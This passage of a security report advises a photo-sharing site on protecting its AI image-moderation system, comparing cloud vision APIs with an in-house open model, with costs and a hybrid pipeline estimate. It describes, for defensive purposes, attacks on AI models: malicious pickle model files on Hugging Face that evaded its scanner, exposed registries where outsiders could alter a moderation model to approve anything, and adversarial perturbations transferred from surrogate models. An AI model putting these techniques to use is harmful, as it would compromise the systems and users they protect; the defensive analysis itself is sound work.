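*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) criticises NIST's classification as complex and repetitive, noting that one attack, model poisoning, has three separate identifiers. It also points out that OWASP's best-known AI list covers mainly language models. ATLAS is moving towards language models too. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques and expanded coverage of these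 models and AI agents. A NIST guide that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI might fill some gaps, but it is unfinished. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and its page for the project, since renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

For the photo site, the main recommendations have quite different support:

| Practice | What supports it |
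|---|---|
| Keep keys off web pages and restrict them | Exposed keys and thefts in practice |
| Publish the copy that the provider checked | Tests on live services |
| Retest a fixed set of pictures | Changed answers on live services |
| Set thresholds on the site's own pictures | Large differences between services and categories |
| Limit and monitor queries | Laboratory trials, with known ways around them |
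| Separate accounts and replace keys | Mainly general security judgement |
| Remove metadata and protect logs | General security judgement |

### Running an open model in-house

The site could avoid much of this by downloading an open model and running it on its own servers. No outside company would receive the pictures for checking, train on them or replace the model without warning. The site would have no provider key to steal. It would still hold its users' pictures, though, and have the same legal duties when someone uploaded an illegal one.

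Downloading a model adds a new risk, because some model files use a format called pickle, which can run any program when a computer opens the file. ATLAS includes a 2025 case in which researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that gave an attacker control of the computer. The attackers had corrupted the files so that the malicious code ran before loading failed, and Hugging Face's scanner missed them. Hugging Face removed the models and updated the scanner. A site can avoid this danger by accepting only formats that store numbers without code, and it should also confirm that the account offering the model belongs to the model's maker.

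The site would also have to protect the model after installing it. In 2023, Trend Micro found more than 8,000 misconfigured private registries exposed to the internet. These registries store packaged software for servers to download. About 70% let outsiders change their contents, and together the registries held more than 1,000 AI models. Anyone who could alter a moderation model in one of them could make it approve whatever they liked. With a cloud vision API, the provider protects the model, and a large provider probably does this better than a small site.

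An open model's public parameters also help an attacker who knows or guesses which model the site uses. Training the model further on the site's own pictures would change its copy, but perturbations often transfer between related models. Keeping a commercial model's parameters secret is only a modest advantage, though, because attacks developed on public surrogate models have worked well.

At this size, cost isn't enough to decide between a rented server and a cloud service. A suitable server rented at $1 an hour would cost about $720 a month, which is within the range of the cloud services' prices, and a few hours of an engineer's time would cost more than the difference. At 100 million uploads a month, the money spent on the provider's fees could pay for a specialist team instead.

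A site mainly worried about privacy could combine the two. Suppose an in-house model sends only the most suspicious tenth of uploads to the cloud, and that this tenth contains 98% of the prohibited pictures. The provider would receive 100,000 pictures instead of a million. If its detector still caught 90% of the prohibited ones it received, the site would catch 882 a month instead of 900. The site would miss 18 more pictures a month, and it would have to maintain both systems and measure whether its own model found that 98%.
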